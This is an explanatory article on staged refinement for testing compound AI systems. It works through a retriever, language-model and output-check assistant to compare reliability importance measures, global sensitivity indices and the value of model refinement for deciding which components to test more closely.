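# Deciding which parts of a complex AI system to test in more detail

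## The problem and the basic terms

Staged refinement is a way of deciding which parts of a complex system to test closely when there are too many to test them all thoroughly. The evaluator starts with a rough description of the whole system, works out which parts most affect the overall result, examines those parts in more detail, and then repeats the process using the new results.

The method is relevant to AI because most people use AI models inside larger products. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for tuning such products, defines a compound AI system as one that handles a task with several interacting components rather than a single trained model. A *component* is a part with its own inputs and outputs, and several components together form a *subsystem*. What counts as a component depends on the scale. *Test and Evaluation Framework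 for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a satellite network, where sensors and control software are components of a satellite, and the finished satellite is a component of the network.

A more ordinary example is an assistant that answers employees' questions about their company's rules. A retriever searches the company's documents and returns a few passages. A language model writes an answer from those passages. An output check then blocks the answer if it contains, for example, someone's personal data. Real products usually have more parts, such as a filter on incoming questions, but these three are enough to show the difficulty.

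### Why nobody can test everything

The first obstacle is the number of ways to combine the parts. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Atlas*, counted 72 configurations of a small question-answering pipeline with three retrieval depths, two models for re-ordering retrieved passages, two re-ordering depths and six language models. Adding a router that sends easy questions to a smaller model raises the count to 288, and adding a loop in which a critic model sends weak answers back for revision raises it to 1,728.

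Each configuration needs many questions. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives a rule of thumb of 400 to 600 test cases per version for a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points in the pass rate. The usual formula gives a number in that range for systems that pass at least 90% of tests, but almost 1,600 for systems that pass about 50%. At 500 cases each, the 72 configurations take 36,000 runs and the 1,728 take 864,000. The smaller number is feasible, since *RAG-TESTER* (2026), an automated testing tool for systems of this type, made 72,000 runs on 24 configurations. Most teams could not make 864,000 runs, and even those would cover only one set of questions.

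A single pass on a question is also weaker evidence than it would be in ordinary software. Language models show *run-to-run variation*, which means the same system may produce a different result when given the same input again. Commey notes that this happens even with deliberate randomness turned off, because of rounding in the hardware and the way servers batch requests. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, points out that a system that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Providers also sometimes update their models without notice, so old results can become out of date.

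Covering arrays partly solve the problem of having too many combinations to test. Lanus and colleagues describe them as test plans in which every pair (or every triple) of settings appears together at least once. The number of tests then grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. This works well for faults that appear whenever two particular settings are combined, although the plan does not by itself identify which pair caused the fault. It works less well for language models, where a bad pairing may only lower the success rate from 95% to 85%, a change too small to detect in one run.

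### What each kind of test misses

An *end-to-end test* runs the whole system and scores the final result. It comes closest to what a user experiences, but it doesn't show which part caused a failure. If an assistant that answers questions from retrieved passages gives a wrong answer, the score is the same whether the retriever returned the wrong passage or the model misread the right one. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026), a framework for tracing disturbances through AI pipelines, describes this as detecting symptoms without locating causes.

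End-to-end tests can also miss a fault. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that an application may answer correctly even though it retrieved irrelevant documents. Commey gives the example of a system that is asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Its retriever returns a page on Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*, but the model answers "Shakespeare" from memory, and a test that scores only the answer marks it correct. The retriever's fault stays hidden until someone asks about a company rule that was not in the model's training data.

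A *component test* examines one component alone, on inputs the tester chooses. It shows where a weakness lies, but the chosen inputs may differ from what the component receives in use. For example, testers tend to give the language model clean, relevant passages, while a working retriever also returns some irrelevant ones. Nilayam and Nayak describe a commercial pipeline whose operators had raised the number of retrieved text fragments from 10 to 20 without updating the reference data for their component tests. The reference data then covered at most half of what the retriever returned. End-to-end tests did not detect the mismatch, and in the component tests it would have looked like a fault in the components.

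Components that pass tests on their own can also fail when combined. Lanus and colleagues describe off-the-shelf control software that was not written for the range of values a particular sensor produces. In the question-answering pipeline of Gravara and colleagues, the same language model can answer a question correctly when one re-ordering model selects the passages but fail when another does. This is an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one component depends on the state of another. Interactions can affect safety too. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) cites work by An and colleagues in which adding retrieval made language models less safe, so a good safety score for the model alone may not hold for the product.

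The IMDA guidelines also recommend running the system with and without a given component. This requires two full end-to-end tests. It captures interactions that a component test would miss, but it measures the effect of removing a component entirely, and components more often get slightly worse than disappear.

### The procedure

Staged refinement uses both kinds of test and spends them unevenly. For the assistant it would go as follows.

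1. Draw the components and the connections between them. The question goes to the retriever and to the language model, the passages go to the model, and the answer goes through the check to the user.
2. Build a *coarse model*, a simplified description that is cheap to compute and predicts the overall result from a few numbers per component. The numbers can come from a small round of tests, from old records or from experts' guesses.
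3. Estimate the *sensitivity* of the result to each component, meaning how much the result changes when that component, or the estimate of it, changes. The evaluator can do this on paper with the coarse model, or on the real system by corrupting a component's output on purpose (*fault injection*) and watching how far the error travels (*error propagation*). A cheap first round that sets aside the components that seem not to matter is called *screening*.
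4. Refine the influential parts. *Refinement* means replacing a rough part of the model or the test plan with a more detailed one. If the output check matters most, test it on a thousand answers instead of fifty, or split its mistakes into harmful answers that it let through and good answers that it blocked.
5. Update the coarse model with the results and estimate the sensitivities again, since the order may have changed.
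6. Stop when more detail would not change the decision. If the company will release the assistant at any success rate above 80%, and every plausible value of the remaining unknowns leaves the rate above 80%, then further tests have no value for that decision, however uncertain some component remains.

Using early test results to decide what to test next is common advice. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends testing a small sample first to expose early problems and set priorities, then a larger one. Lanus and colleagues describe a more formal version called optimal learning, in which a statistical model fitted to the first results selects the next tests.

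The weak point is that step 3 depends on step 2. If the coarse model leaves out the connection through which a component causes damage, the component will look harmless and screening will set it aside. Later rounds will then concentrate on the other components, and the loop does not guarantee that anyone will return to the one set aside.

### Three stages in series

The simplest coarse model is a multiplication. Suppose that the assistant's retriever finds the needed passage 99% of the time, that the language model writes a correct answer 95% of the time, and that the output check lets a correct answer through 90% of the time and blocks the rest by mistake. The stages stand in series, so the user gets a correct answer only if all three succeed, and if they succeed independently the probability of that is

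0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.846,

or about 84.6%. Independence means that knowing whether one stage succeeded tells you nothing about the chance that another did. The 84.6% depends on it: with the same three rates the whole could succeed as often as 90% of the time if the failures fell on the same questions, and as rarely as 84% if they never coincided.

That range is fairly narrow, and wrong rates can cause larger errors. If the 95% came from a component test with tidy passages, and the model manages only 80% on the passages the retriever actually returns, the product falls to about 71%.

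Gravara and colleagues ranked configurations by the product of their stages' separately measured accuracies, then compared that ranking with one from end-to-end measurements. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.295 for the simple pipeline, 0.186 with the router, and 0.068 with the router and the loop. In all three cases, the five configurations with the highest products included none of the five that performed best end to end. Ranking whole configurations is a different task from finding the weakest component of one system, so the result does not rule out multiplication as a first guess. It does suggest replacing that guess early, and even earlier in systems with branches and loops.

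### Pipelines, agents and single networks

The procedure presupposes that somebody can draw the diagram in step 1. How far that holds depends on the architecture.

In a *fixed pipeline*, engineers have written the order of the steps into the code. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this a workflow. The assistant is a fixed pipeline because every question passes through the same three stages. A fixed pipeline may contain branches, so Lee and colleagues represent a system as a graph whose connections switch on or off depending on the question and the intermediate results. All the possible connections are still set before the system runs.

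An *agent* is a system in which the language model chooses its own steps and tools as it runs. Given the same question, it might search once, nine times, or not at all, so the sequence of steps can differ from run to run, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. The model is also hard to separate from the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls, and Anthropic says that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together. Singapore AISI considers it sensible to check whether a fixed workflow called its tools in the intended order, but misleading to apply the same check to an open-ended agent, which may reach the right goal by another route. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that use retrieval, therefore adds a level of evaluation between the component and the whole system, in which the evaluator checks the sequence of steps for compounding errors and endless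 loops.

The layers of a *single neural network* are connected so that engineers can calculate how the output responds to a small change in any internal number, which they can't do for a pipeline of separate programs. But the training process, not a designer, determined what each part does, so no part has a specification to test it against. Evaluators have to propose the components themselves, and the boundaries they draw may not be clean.

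### Three aims

People test for different reasons, and the best way to spend a test budget depends on the reason.

One aim is to estimate the assistant's overall reliability. The tester draws questions at random from real use, runs the whole assistant on them and counts the correct answers. With 500 questions and a true success rate of 84.6%, the estimate will usually be within about three points of the truth. This doesn't require testing any components, but the sample has to follow the *operational profile*, the record of how often users make each kind of request.

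Another aim is to find failures so that someone can fix them. The tester chooses inputs likely to cause failures, such as long tables, ambiguous wording and questions that the documents do not answer. Software engineers call this debug testing, to distinguish it from operational or acceptance testing. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) traces the distinction to Frankl and colleagues. *RAG-TESTER* is an example of debug testing. Its 72,000 runs produced 21,633 failures, but this 30% rate is a poor guide to how often users would meet a failure. The tool generated the questions, real-world PDFs exposed far more failures than generated documents did, and the automatic grader had a precision of 80.6%, so perhaps a fifth of the reported failures were false alarms. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes a similar point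 about hard public benchmarks, whose curated tasks expose weaknesses but do not reproduce anyone's actual use. However, according to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper on autonomous vehicles, some research has found that sampling from real use can uncover more bugs than a directed search.

The remaining aim is to choose what to improve, and a count of failures is a poor guide. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2 failures a year, while removing a hundred faults that each cause one every 5,000 years prevents only 0.02. In the assistant, a perfect retriever would raise the success rate from 84.6% to 85.5%, a perfect language model to 89.1% and a perfect output check to 94.1%. Improving the check could therefore help most, and further tests of the retriever can wait if its 99% figure is roughly right. The effort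 required may still change the order. A team that can halve the model's errors in an afternoon, for a gain of about two points, should probably do so before starting a year's work on the check.

The calculation again depends on the operational profile, which *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) describes as often unknown at the time of testing. If the employees turn out to ask mostly about old scanned contracts that the retriever cannot read, the 99% figure is wrong for them and the retriever moves to the top of the list.

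## Theory: measuring how much each component matters

One measure of how much a component matters is the gain from making it perfect. By that measure, the assistant's output check ranked ahead of its language model and its retriever. Engineers and statisticians have proposed many other measures, and the ranking can change with the measure used. Some need only the coarse model and one number per component. Others measure how much of the uncertainty in the result comes from each component, so the evaluator also has to supply a range of plausible values for every number.

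### Importance measures from reliability engineering

Reliability engineers write the reliability of a whole system, h, as a function of the reliabilities of its components, p₁ to pₙ. For the assistant, h = p₁ × p₂ × p₃. The *Birnbaum importance* of component i, which the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in the late 1960s, is the derivative

Bᵢ = ∂h/∂pᵢ,

or the rate at which the system improves as component i improves and the others stay the same. For stages in series this is the product of the other stages' rates:

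- retriever: 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855
- language model: 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891
- output check: 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.941

One more percentage point on the output check therefore adds about 0.94 points to the whole, and one more on the retriever about 0.86.

*Component Importance*, Rausand's slides for a textbook on system reliability, gives two equivalent definitions of Bᵢ. The first is the system's reliability when component i certainly works minus its reliability when component i certainly fails. The second is the probability that the other components are in a state where the system works if component i works and fails if component i fails. The first is easier to compute, since it takes two evaluations of the coarse model per component. An evaluator can also approximate the difference on the real system by running the assistant once with hand-picked correct passages and once with none.

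Birnbaum importance does not depend on the component's own reliability. The assistant's three Birnbaum values are within 10% of one another, although the output check fails ten times as often as the retriever. Multiplying Bᵢ by the component's failure rate, 1 − pᵢ, corrects for this and gives the *improvement potential*, which is the gain from making the component perfect. The choice of measure matters even more when one component can cover for another. Suppose an assistant needs only one of its two retrievers to succeed, and they succeed independently 90% and 60% of the time. The stronger one has a Birnbaum importance of 0.4 and the weaker one 0.1, but making either one perfect would gain the same four percentage points.

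An evaluator who has the system diagram but no success rates can compute *structural importance*, a version of the measure that treats every combination of working and failed components as equally likely. *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024) lists it as one of Birnbaum's three classes of measure. Of the other two, one uses reliabilities at a fixed time and the other uses whole lifetime distributions. In the three-stage assistant, each stage has a structural importance of 1/4. Adding a second retriever as backup lowers each retriever to 1/8 and raises the language model and the output check to 3/8, so the diagram alone suggests looking at those two first.

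The *Fussell-Vesely measure* starts from failures that have happened. A minimal cut set is a smallest group of components whose joint failure brings the system down. The measure is

FVᵢ = P(at least one minimal cut set containing component i has failed, given that the system has failed).

In a series system every stage is a cut set by itself, so FVᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − h). The output check has failed in 65% of the assistant's failures, the language model in 33% and the retriever in 7%. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because two stages can fail on the same question. The main drawback is having to list the cut sets, which is easy here but laborious in a system with many branches.

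Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined two further measures, now usually written as ratios, in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Risk reduction worth* is the system's present failure probability divided by its failure probability if the component were perfect, and it helps to choose improvements. *Risk achievement worth* is the system's failure probability with the component broken divided by its present failure probability, and it indicates which components keep the risk from rising.

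| Component | Birnbaum | Improvement potential | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 0.855 | 0.009 | 0.07 | 1.06 | 6.5 |
| Language model | 0.891 | 0.045 | 0.33 | 1.41 | 6.5 |
| Output check | 0.941 | 0.094 | 0.65 | 2.58 | 6.5 |

Risk achievement worth is the same for every stage in series, because the system fails if any one of them fails. It is more useful for a safeguard that rarely fails. *Importance Measures* (Politecnico di Milano, 2025) distinguishes components whose failures contribute much to the risk from components that play a large part in preventing it. A filter that almost never misses a harmful answer is the second kind. Its Fussell-Vesely value may be very small and its risk achievement worth very large, so a team that looked only at Fussell-Vesely might stop testing the filter and not notice when it got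 worse.

Nuclear regulators have long experience with these measures, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises them, warned in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that a group of parts may matter even when no single part does. For example, if two filters each miss 1% of harmful answers, independently, each has a Birnbaum importance of only 0.01 because the other catches 99% of what it misses, but removing both would let every harmful answer through. The committee also warned that an incomplete risk model, such as one that leaves out fires or human performance, distorts the importance of everything in it, and it called the choice of thresholds somewhat arbitrary. Some plants put a part in the high category if its Fussell-Vesely value exceeded 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeded 2, or if either was very large, while others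 used different numbers. That rule would put all three of the assistant's stages in the high category, so thresholds made for systems that rarely fail are of little use for one that fails 15% of the time.

Rausand nevertheless recommends a small-scale form of staged refinement, which is to start with rough estimates, compute each component's Birnbaum importance Bᵢ, and use most of the remaining time to get good data for the components with high values. Considering how uncertain each estimate is also seems necessary. An error in the estimated success rate pᵢ shifts the result by Bᵢ times the error, so a component with a moderate Bᵢ and a very uncertain success rate can need more testing than one with a high Bᵢ and a well-established rate.

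### One-at-a-time changes

Many coarse models are not built from success rates. Their inputs may be the number of retrieved passages, the length of the prompt or an expert's guess about how often users ask hard questions. The simplest way to measure sensitivity in such a model is to choose a baseline, change one input by a small amount Δ, and compute

[Y(x with xᵢ + Δ) − Y(x)] / Δ,

where Y is the result and x is the list of inputs. Hossain, Sidje and Mostafa (2025), in *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis*, call this local sensitivity, and rescale it so that inputs with different units become comparable. With k inputs it takes k + 1 runs, one for the baseline and one for each change. No cheaper method tests every input separately. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, report that most applications still use one-at-a-time changes, and consider the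 result a perfunctory test of a model's robustness.

A small example shows why. Let

Y = X1 + 2·X2·X3,

where the three inputs are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One could read Y as the quality of an answer, X1 as the clarity of the question, X2 as the length of the retrieved passages and X3 as the language model's skill with long texts, all measured from their averages. Long passages help a model that handles them well and harm one that does not. For an average model the length makes no difference.

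The natural baseline sets all three inputs to their average of zero, which gives Y = 0. Raising X1 alone to 1 raises Y to 1. Raising X2 alone to 1 leaves Y at 0, because 2 × 1 × 0 = 0, and the same is true of X3. An evaluator who screened on these results would keep X1 and drop the two inputs that cause most of the variation. If the baseline had been X2 = X3 = 1, raising either of them by 1 would have changed Y by 2, twice the effect of X1, and the ranking would have been reversed.

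Changing one input at a time misses more of the possible settings as the number of inputs grows. If each input is scaled to run from −1 to 1, the possible settings fill a cube. All the points reached by changing one input at a time from the centre lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With three inputs, this ball takes up 52% of the cube's volume, but with ten it takes up only 0.25%.

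### Morris screening

In *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991), the statistician Max Morris proposed a fix that requires few runs. The evaluator repeats the one-at-a-time procedure from several random starting points, each time changing the inputs one after another in random order and leaving each at its new value. Each repetition takes k + 1 runs and yields one *elementary effect* per input, computed with the formula above. Uranie's *The Morris screening method*, a guide to a statistical software package, gives 5 to 10 as the usual number of repetitions. In total, r repetitions take r(k + 1) runs, or 110 for ten inputs and ten repetitions.

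The evaluator then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each input's elementary effects. According to *Sampling Designs*, part of the documentation for the Python package pyDOE3, the mean indicates the input's overall influence, and the standard deviation indicates whether its effect is non-linear or depends on other inputs. In the example, every elementary effect of X1 is exactly 1, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0. An elementary effect of X2 is 2·X3, which is positive from some starting points and negative from others. The mean of these effects is 0 and their standard deviation is 2.

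So an evaluator who ranked inputs by the plain mean would drop X2 and X3 again. Averaging the absolute sizes of the effects, a quantity usually written μ*, fixes this. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, μ* is about 1.6 for X2 and X3 and 1 for X1, which is the right order. In the manual page *morris*, Pujol describes an R function for the method that computes all three summaries, and strongly recommends rescaling the inputs first, because otherwise the ranking depends partly on their units.

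Morris designed the method for deterministic programs. It does not assume that few inputs matter, that the result moves in one direction with each input, or that a simple polynomial describes the model well. On a system with run-to-run variation, each elementary effect is the difference between two noisy scores. If each score comes from 500 fresh questions and the success rate is near 85%, the difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so any effect under four or five points is hard to tell from noise. The noise also inflates the standard deviation of the effects, which can make a component that has no effect look like one with interactions. Using the same questions for every score reduces the problem.

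Even without noise, a large standard deviation can come from an interaction between inputs or a curved response to one input, and it does not identify which inputs interact. Morris screening is best as a first round. mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, a guide to the method, mentions a sequential version that needs fewer runs.

### Sobol indices

Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, describes a way to divide the variation in a model's result exactly. Any reasonably well-behaved model can be written as the sum of a constant, a function of each input alone, a function of each pair, and so on up to a function of all the inputs. If the inputs are independent and each part averages to zero over any of its inputs, the variances of the parts add to the variance of the result.

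The *first-order index* is the share of the variance that one input explains by itself:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result for a given value of Xᵢ. The *total-order index* adds every interaction in which the input takes part:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

Sᵢ is the average fraction by which the variance would fall if we learned Xᵢ exactly, and Tᵢ is the average fraction that would remain if we learned everything except Xᵢ.

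For Y = X1 + 2·X2·X3 the calculation fits in a few lines.

1. *Total variance.* X1 contributes 1. The product 2·X2·X3 has mean 0, so its variance is the mean of its square, 4 × E[X2²] × E[X3²] = 4. The two terms are uncorrelated, which makes the total 5.
2. *First-order indices.* For a given X1 the average of Y is X1, which has variance 1, so S₁ = 1/5 = 0.2. For a given X2 the average of Y is 2·X2 × E[X3] = 0, whatever X2 is. An average that never moves has no variance, so S₂ = 0, and likewise S₃ = 0.
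3. *Total-order indices.* Someone who knows X2 and X3 is left with the variance of X1, so T₁ = 1/5 = 0.2. Someone who knows X1 and X3 is left with a variance of 4·X3², which averages 4, so T₂ = 4/5 = 0.8, and likewise T₃ = 0.8.

The first-order indices add up to 0.2, and the interaction between X2 and X3 accounts for the other 0.8. The total-order indices add up to 1.8 because they count that interaction twice. So a first-order index of zero is not a good reason to drop an input, even though the method samples the whole range. Sobol′ warned that ranking inputs by first-order indices is insufficient when the indices add up to much less than 1, and gave the example of two chemical elements that matter mainly through the compounds they form together.

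A small total-order index is a much better reason. Sobol′ proved that if an evaluator fixes an input, or a group of inputs, at one randomly chosen value, the resulting error will be less than three times the total-order index at least half the time. The error is measured on a scale where 1 is the error of always predicting the average. Fixing an input with an index of 0.01 will therefore probably give an error of less than 3% of the variance. In the example, fixing X2 at zero reduces the model to Y = X1 and gives an error of 0.8, nearly as bad as always predicting the average. Because the theorem also covers groups, an evaluator can test a set of seemingly minor components together and catch the case of the two filters.

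If each stage of the assistant succeeds or fails independently at its own rate, the first-order indices are 0.06 for the retriever, 0.29 for the language model and 0.61 for the output check. They sum to 0.96, so interactions account for only about 4% of the variance. Ranking the stages by these indices alone is therefore safe under the independence assumption, but the coarse model contains only the interactions that its builder included.

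The drawback is the amount of computation. With k inputs there are 2ᵏ − 1 indices, and ten inputs already have 45 pairs, so analysts usually compute only the first-order and total-order indices. Lo Piano and colleagues describe a standard way to estimate the total-order indices. The analyst draws N random settings and runs the model on each, then changes only input i in every setting and runs the model again. Half the average squared difference between the paired results, divided by the variance of the result, estimates Tᵢ. Doing this for all inputs takes N(k + 1) runs. With N = 1,000 and ten inputs, that is 11,000 runs, a hundred times as many as Morris screening.

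A spreadsheet can do 11,000 runs in a moment, but an AI system may have to answer hundreds of questions for each run. An AI system's results can also vary between runs with the same settings. This noise adds to the squared differences, so every component appears to have some influence. The evaluator can measure how much it adds by rerunning the system with unchanged settings, and subtract that amount.

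*Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce the number of runs needed. The analyst fits a Gaussian process to a limited number of real runs, then computes the indices from the fitted model. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the result at untested settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. If the analyst uses only the average prediction, that prediction has to be accurate over the entire range of inputs, which may still take many runs. Drawing many possible functions from the fitted process is safer because it also shows how uncertain each index is.

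### Borgonovo's delta

Variance is only one property of a distribution. Borgonovo (2012), in *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure*, proposed to compare whole distributions instead. Let f(y) be the probability density of the result, and f(y | Xᵢ) its density once Xᵢ has a known value. Then

δᵢ = ½ · E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy ].

The integral is the area between the two curves, and the expectation averages it over the possible values of Xᵢ. Delta lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the result does not depend on the input, and the delta of all the inputs together is 1.

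In the example, learning X2 leaves the average of Y at zero but changes its spread. The standard deviation of Y is 1 if X2 = 0 and about 4.1 if X2 = 2. Delta is above zero because the distribution of Y changes with X2, even though the first-order index is exactly zero.

Borgonovo compared the measures on a standard test function with three inputs. One input had a first-order index of only 0.02 but a delta of 0.28, because it acted almost entirely through an interaction. The top-ranked input also differed between variance and delta. On a risk model with seven inputs, the top-ranked input again differed between delta and the total-order index, but the same four inputs ranked lowest on both. If that pattern is general, the choice between these measures matters less for screening than for deciding what to examine first, but two small models are weak evidence.

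If the result is simply pass or fail, delta is the average absolute change in the success rate when we learn a component's state. For the assistant, this is about 0.02 for the retriever, 0.08 for the language model and 0.17 for the output check, which ranks them in the same order as before. For other kinds of results, calculating delta can take an impractical number of runs. Borgonovo's procedure estimates a new distribution for every sampled value of every input, so 1,000 values with 1,000 runs each require a million runs per input. He suggests screening the inputs first and computing delta only for those that remain.

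### Shapley values

First-order indices leave interactions out and total-order indices count them repeatedly. Lloyd Shapley's solution to a problem in game theory, how to divide a group's earnings among its members, avoids both. Let v(S) be the performance of the system when only the components in a set S are present. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the components could join:

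φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain component i, |S| is the number of components in S, and n is the number of components in the system. The values always add up to the difference between the full system and the empty one.

In the example, let v(S) be the share of the variance explained by knowing the inputs in S. X1 adds 0.2 whenever it joins, so its Shapley value is 0.2. X2 adds nothing if it joins before X3 and 0.8 if it joins after. Each happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.4. X3 also gets 0.4, and the three values sum to 1.

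The result depends on what "present" means. Suppose that adding one of the assistant's components to S means replacing it with a perfect version. The 15.4 points lost to failures then divide into 0.9 for the retriever, 4.7 for the language model and 9.7 for the output check, after rounding. If components outside S are instead missing altogether, the assistant gives no correct answers until all three are in place, so each gets a third of the credit. Both calculations are correct, but only the first helps to decide which component to improve.

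An exact calculation needs v for every possible set of components: 8 sets for three components, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Analysts can save runs by sampling random orders, but this introduces some error. Because the Shapley value is an average, it can also hide the effects an evaluator most needs to know about. A component that helps a lot in half of the orders and does equal harm in the other half has a Shapley value of zero.

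### Dependent inputs

Everything so far, except the definitions of delta and the Shapley value, has assumed that inputs are independent, but AI components are often dependent. For example, a vague question makes both the retriever and the language model more likely to fail. Rausand points out that the derivative form of Birnbaum importance does not apply to dependent components, because their individual reliabilities alone do not determine the system's reliability. Sobol's division of the variance is also not unique when inputs are dependent. Borgonovo cites a proof by Bedford that the indices then depend on the order in which the analyst lists the inputs.

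Correlation between inputs can change both indices substantially. If the inputs to Y = X1 + 2·X2·X3 instead follow a normal distribution, and X2 and X3 have a correlation of 0.9, the formulas above show that the first-order index of X2 rises from 0 to 0.79 while its total-order index falls from 0.8 to 0.09. The total-order index falls because X2 adds little variance once X3 is known. X1 has a total-order index of 0.12, so an evaluator who dropped inputs with low total-order indices, which was safe when the inputs were independent, would now drop X2 and X3 before X1.

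Delta and Shapley values remain well defined when inputs are correlated, but they can assign importance to an input that has no effect on the output. If Y equals X1 exactly, and an unused input X2 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1, X2 receives a Shapley value of about 0.4 out of 1. This is reasonable if the goal is to predict failures, since X2 is a good predictor of them, but it would mislead someone trying to prevent failures, because repairing X2 would change nothing.

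### The range of variation

Morris, Sobol and delta results all depend on how far the analyst lets each input vary. In the example, halving the standard deviations of X2 and X3 reduces the variance of their product from 4 to 0.25. The index of X1 then rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the total-order indices of X2 and X3 fall from 0.8 to 0.2, which reverses the ranking even though the equation is the same. The results also depend on the inputs' means. If X2 and X3 have mean 1 instead of 0, their first-order indices rise from 0 to 0.31 each.

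Borgonovo found the same on the seven-input risk model. When each input had an error factor of 2, meaning that its 95th percentile was twice its median, the first-order indices added up to 94%. With error factors of 6 they added up to 57%, so the share of the variance explained by interactions rose from 6% to 43%.

The range assumed for each component therefore needs evidence. Suppose that the output check's success rate could be anywhere between 85% and 95%, and that component tests on tidy documents put the retriever's between 98.5% and 99.5%. If every value in each range is equally likely, uncertainty about the check contributes a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points to the overall success rate, and uncertainty about the retriever contributes 0.2. If scanned contracts could lower the retriever's success rate to 60%, its contribution would be almost 10 points. A range that is too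 narrow makes a component look safe to ignore, and an evaluator who ignores it will not collect the data that would widen the range.

### Variance and rare catastrophes

A component can explain very little of the variance and still cause nearly all the large failures. Suppose that a system's score is the sum of two independent effects. Component A moves the score up and down with a standard deviation of 5 points. Component B has no effect in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and lowers the score by 100 points in the remaining one. The variance from A is 25 and the variance from B is about 1, so B has a first-order index of about 4%, although it causes practically every loss of more than 50 points. A study of 1,000 runs would probably estimate B's index as zero, because there is a 90% chance that the event occurs in none of them.

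Comparing whole distributions doesn't help here. B's delta is about 0.0002, because an event with a probability of one in 10,000 hardly changes the area under a curve. Delta is sensitive to the entire distribution, but weights each part by its probability, not its harm.

It does help to ask instead whether a loss of more than 50 points occurs. For that result, B has a Birnbaum importance of almost 1 and a risk achievement worth of about 10,000. Derennes, Morio and Simatos argue for studying more than whether the failure occurs, and estimate two complementary sensitivity measures with a common procedure. *Target sensitivity* describes which inputs influence whether the failure happens, and *conditional sensitivity* describes which inputs still matter among the cases where it does. Both require examples of the failure, and for events as rare as B's, the evaluator has to provoke them deliberately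 or rely on a coarse model in which someone has already included the path from B to the loss.

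## Theory: when to look closer and how to divide the tests

Sensitivity measures rank components by importance, but they do not show whether another round of tests is worth running or how many tests each component should get. That depends on the resources the tests require and the decision they are meant to inform. In *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty*, Holtzman and Breese (1985) argued that sensitivity analysis should guide how a model is built from the start, not check it afterwards. In their example, whether an engine has metric or English measurements is relevant to the car but unimportant to a buyer who never does repairs, so a model of that buyer's purchase should leave it out.

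### The value of refining a model

Poh and Horvitz (1993), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, turned this idea into a formula. The expected value of a refinement R is

EVR(R) = E[max μₖ] − max E[μₖ],

where both maxima run over the available actions k, and μₖ is the expected utility of action k according to the refined model. The analyst does not know μₖ before doing the refinement, but can give a probability distribution for it. The first term is the average result of refining the model and then choosing the best action. The second is the result of choosing now.

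Their example is a party that could take place in the garden or in the house. On a scale from 0 to 1, the garden is worth 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, and the house is worth 0.57 in sunshine and 0.67 in rain. The garden is therefore better if the chance of rain is below about 39%. The host thinks the chance lies between 30% and 50%, with every value equally likely, so the house has a slightly higher expected value, 0.61 compared with 0.60. A more careful estimate might fall below 39% and change the decision, and Poh and Horvitz value such an estimate at 0.022. If the range were 42% to 50%, the estimate would be worth zero, because the house would be better at every value in that range.

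A *quantitative refinement* improves a probability or the measure of how much the host values each outcome. A *conceptual refinement* defines the outcomes or actions in more detail, for example by splitting rain into drizzle and downpour, or by adding the porch as an option. A *structural refinement* adds or removes a dependency, such as the effect of wind speed on the chance of rain. For the assistant, a quantitative refinement would be testing the output check on a thousand answers instead of fifty. A conceptual one would be adding the option to release the assistant only for typed documents. A structural one would be letting the success rates of both the retriever and the language model depend on whether a document is a scan.

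*Value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before deciding. Poh and Horvitz treat it as a special form of structural refinement, since an observation adds a link in the decision diagram from an uncertain quantity to the decision. Their formula also covers refinements that involve no new observation, so it can be used to show when revising the diagram is worth more than spending the same time on tests.

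A refinement's net value is its value minus the cost of the work and of any extra computation. Poh and Horvitz propose staged refinement, which means computing the net value of every available refinement, carrying out the best one, and repeating until none has a positive net value. This rule is greedy because it values each refinement as if it were the last. They suggest looking two steps ahead when no single step seems worthwhile.

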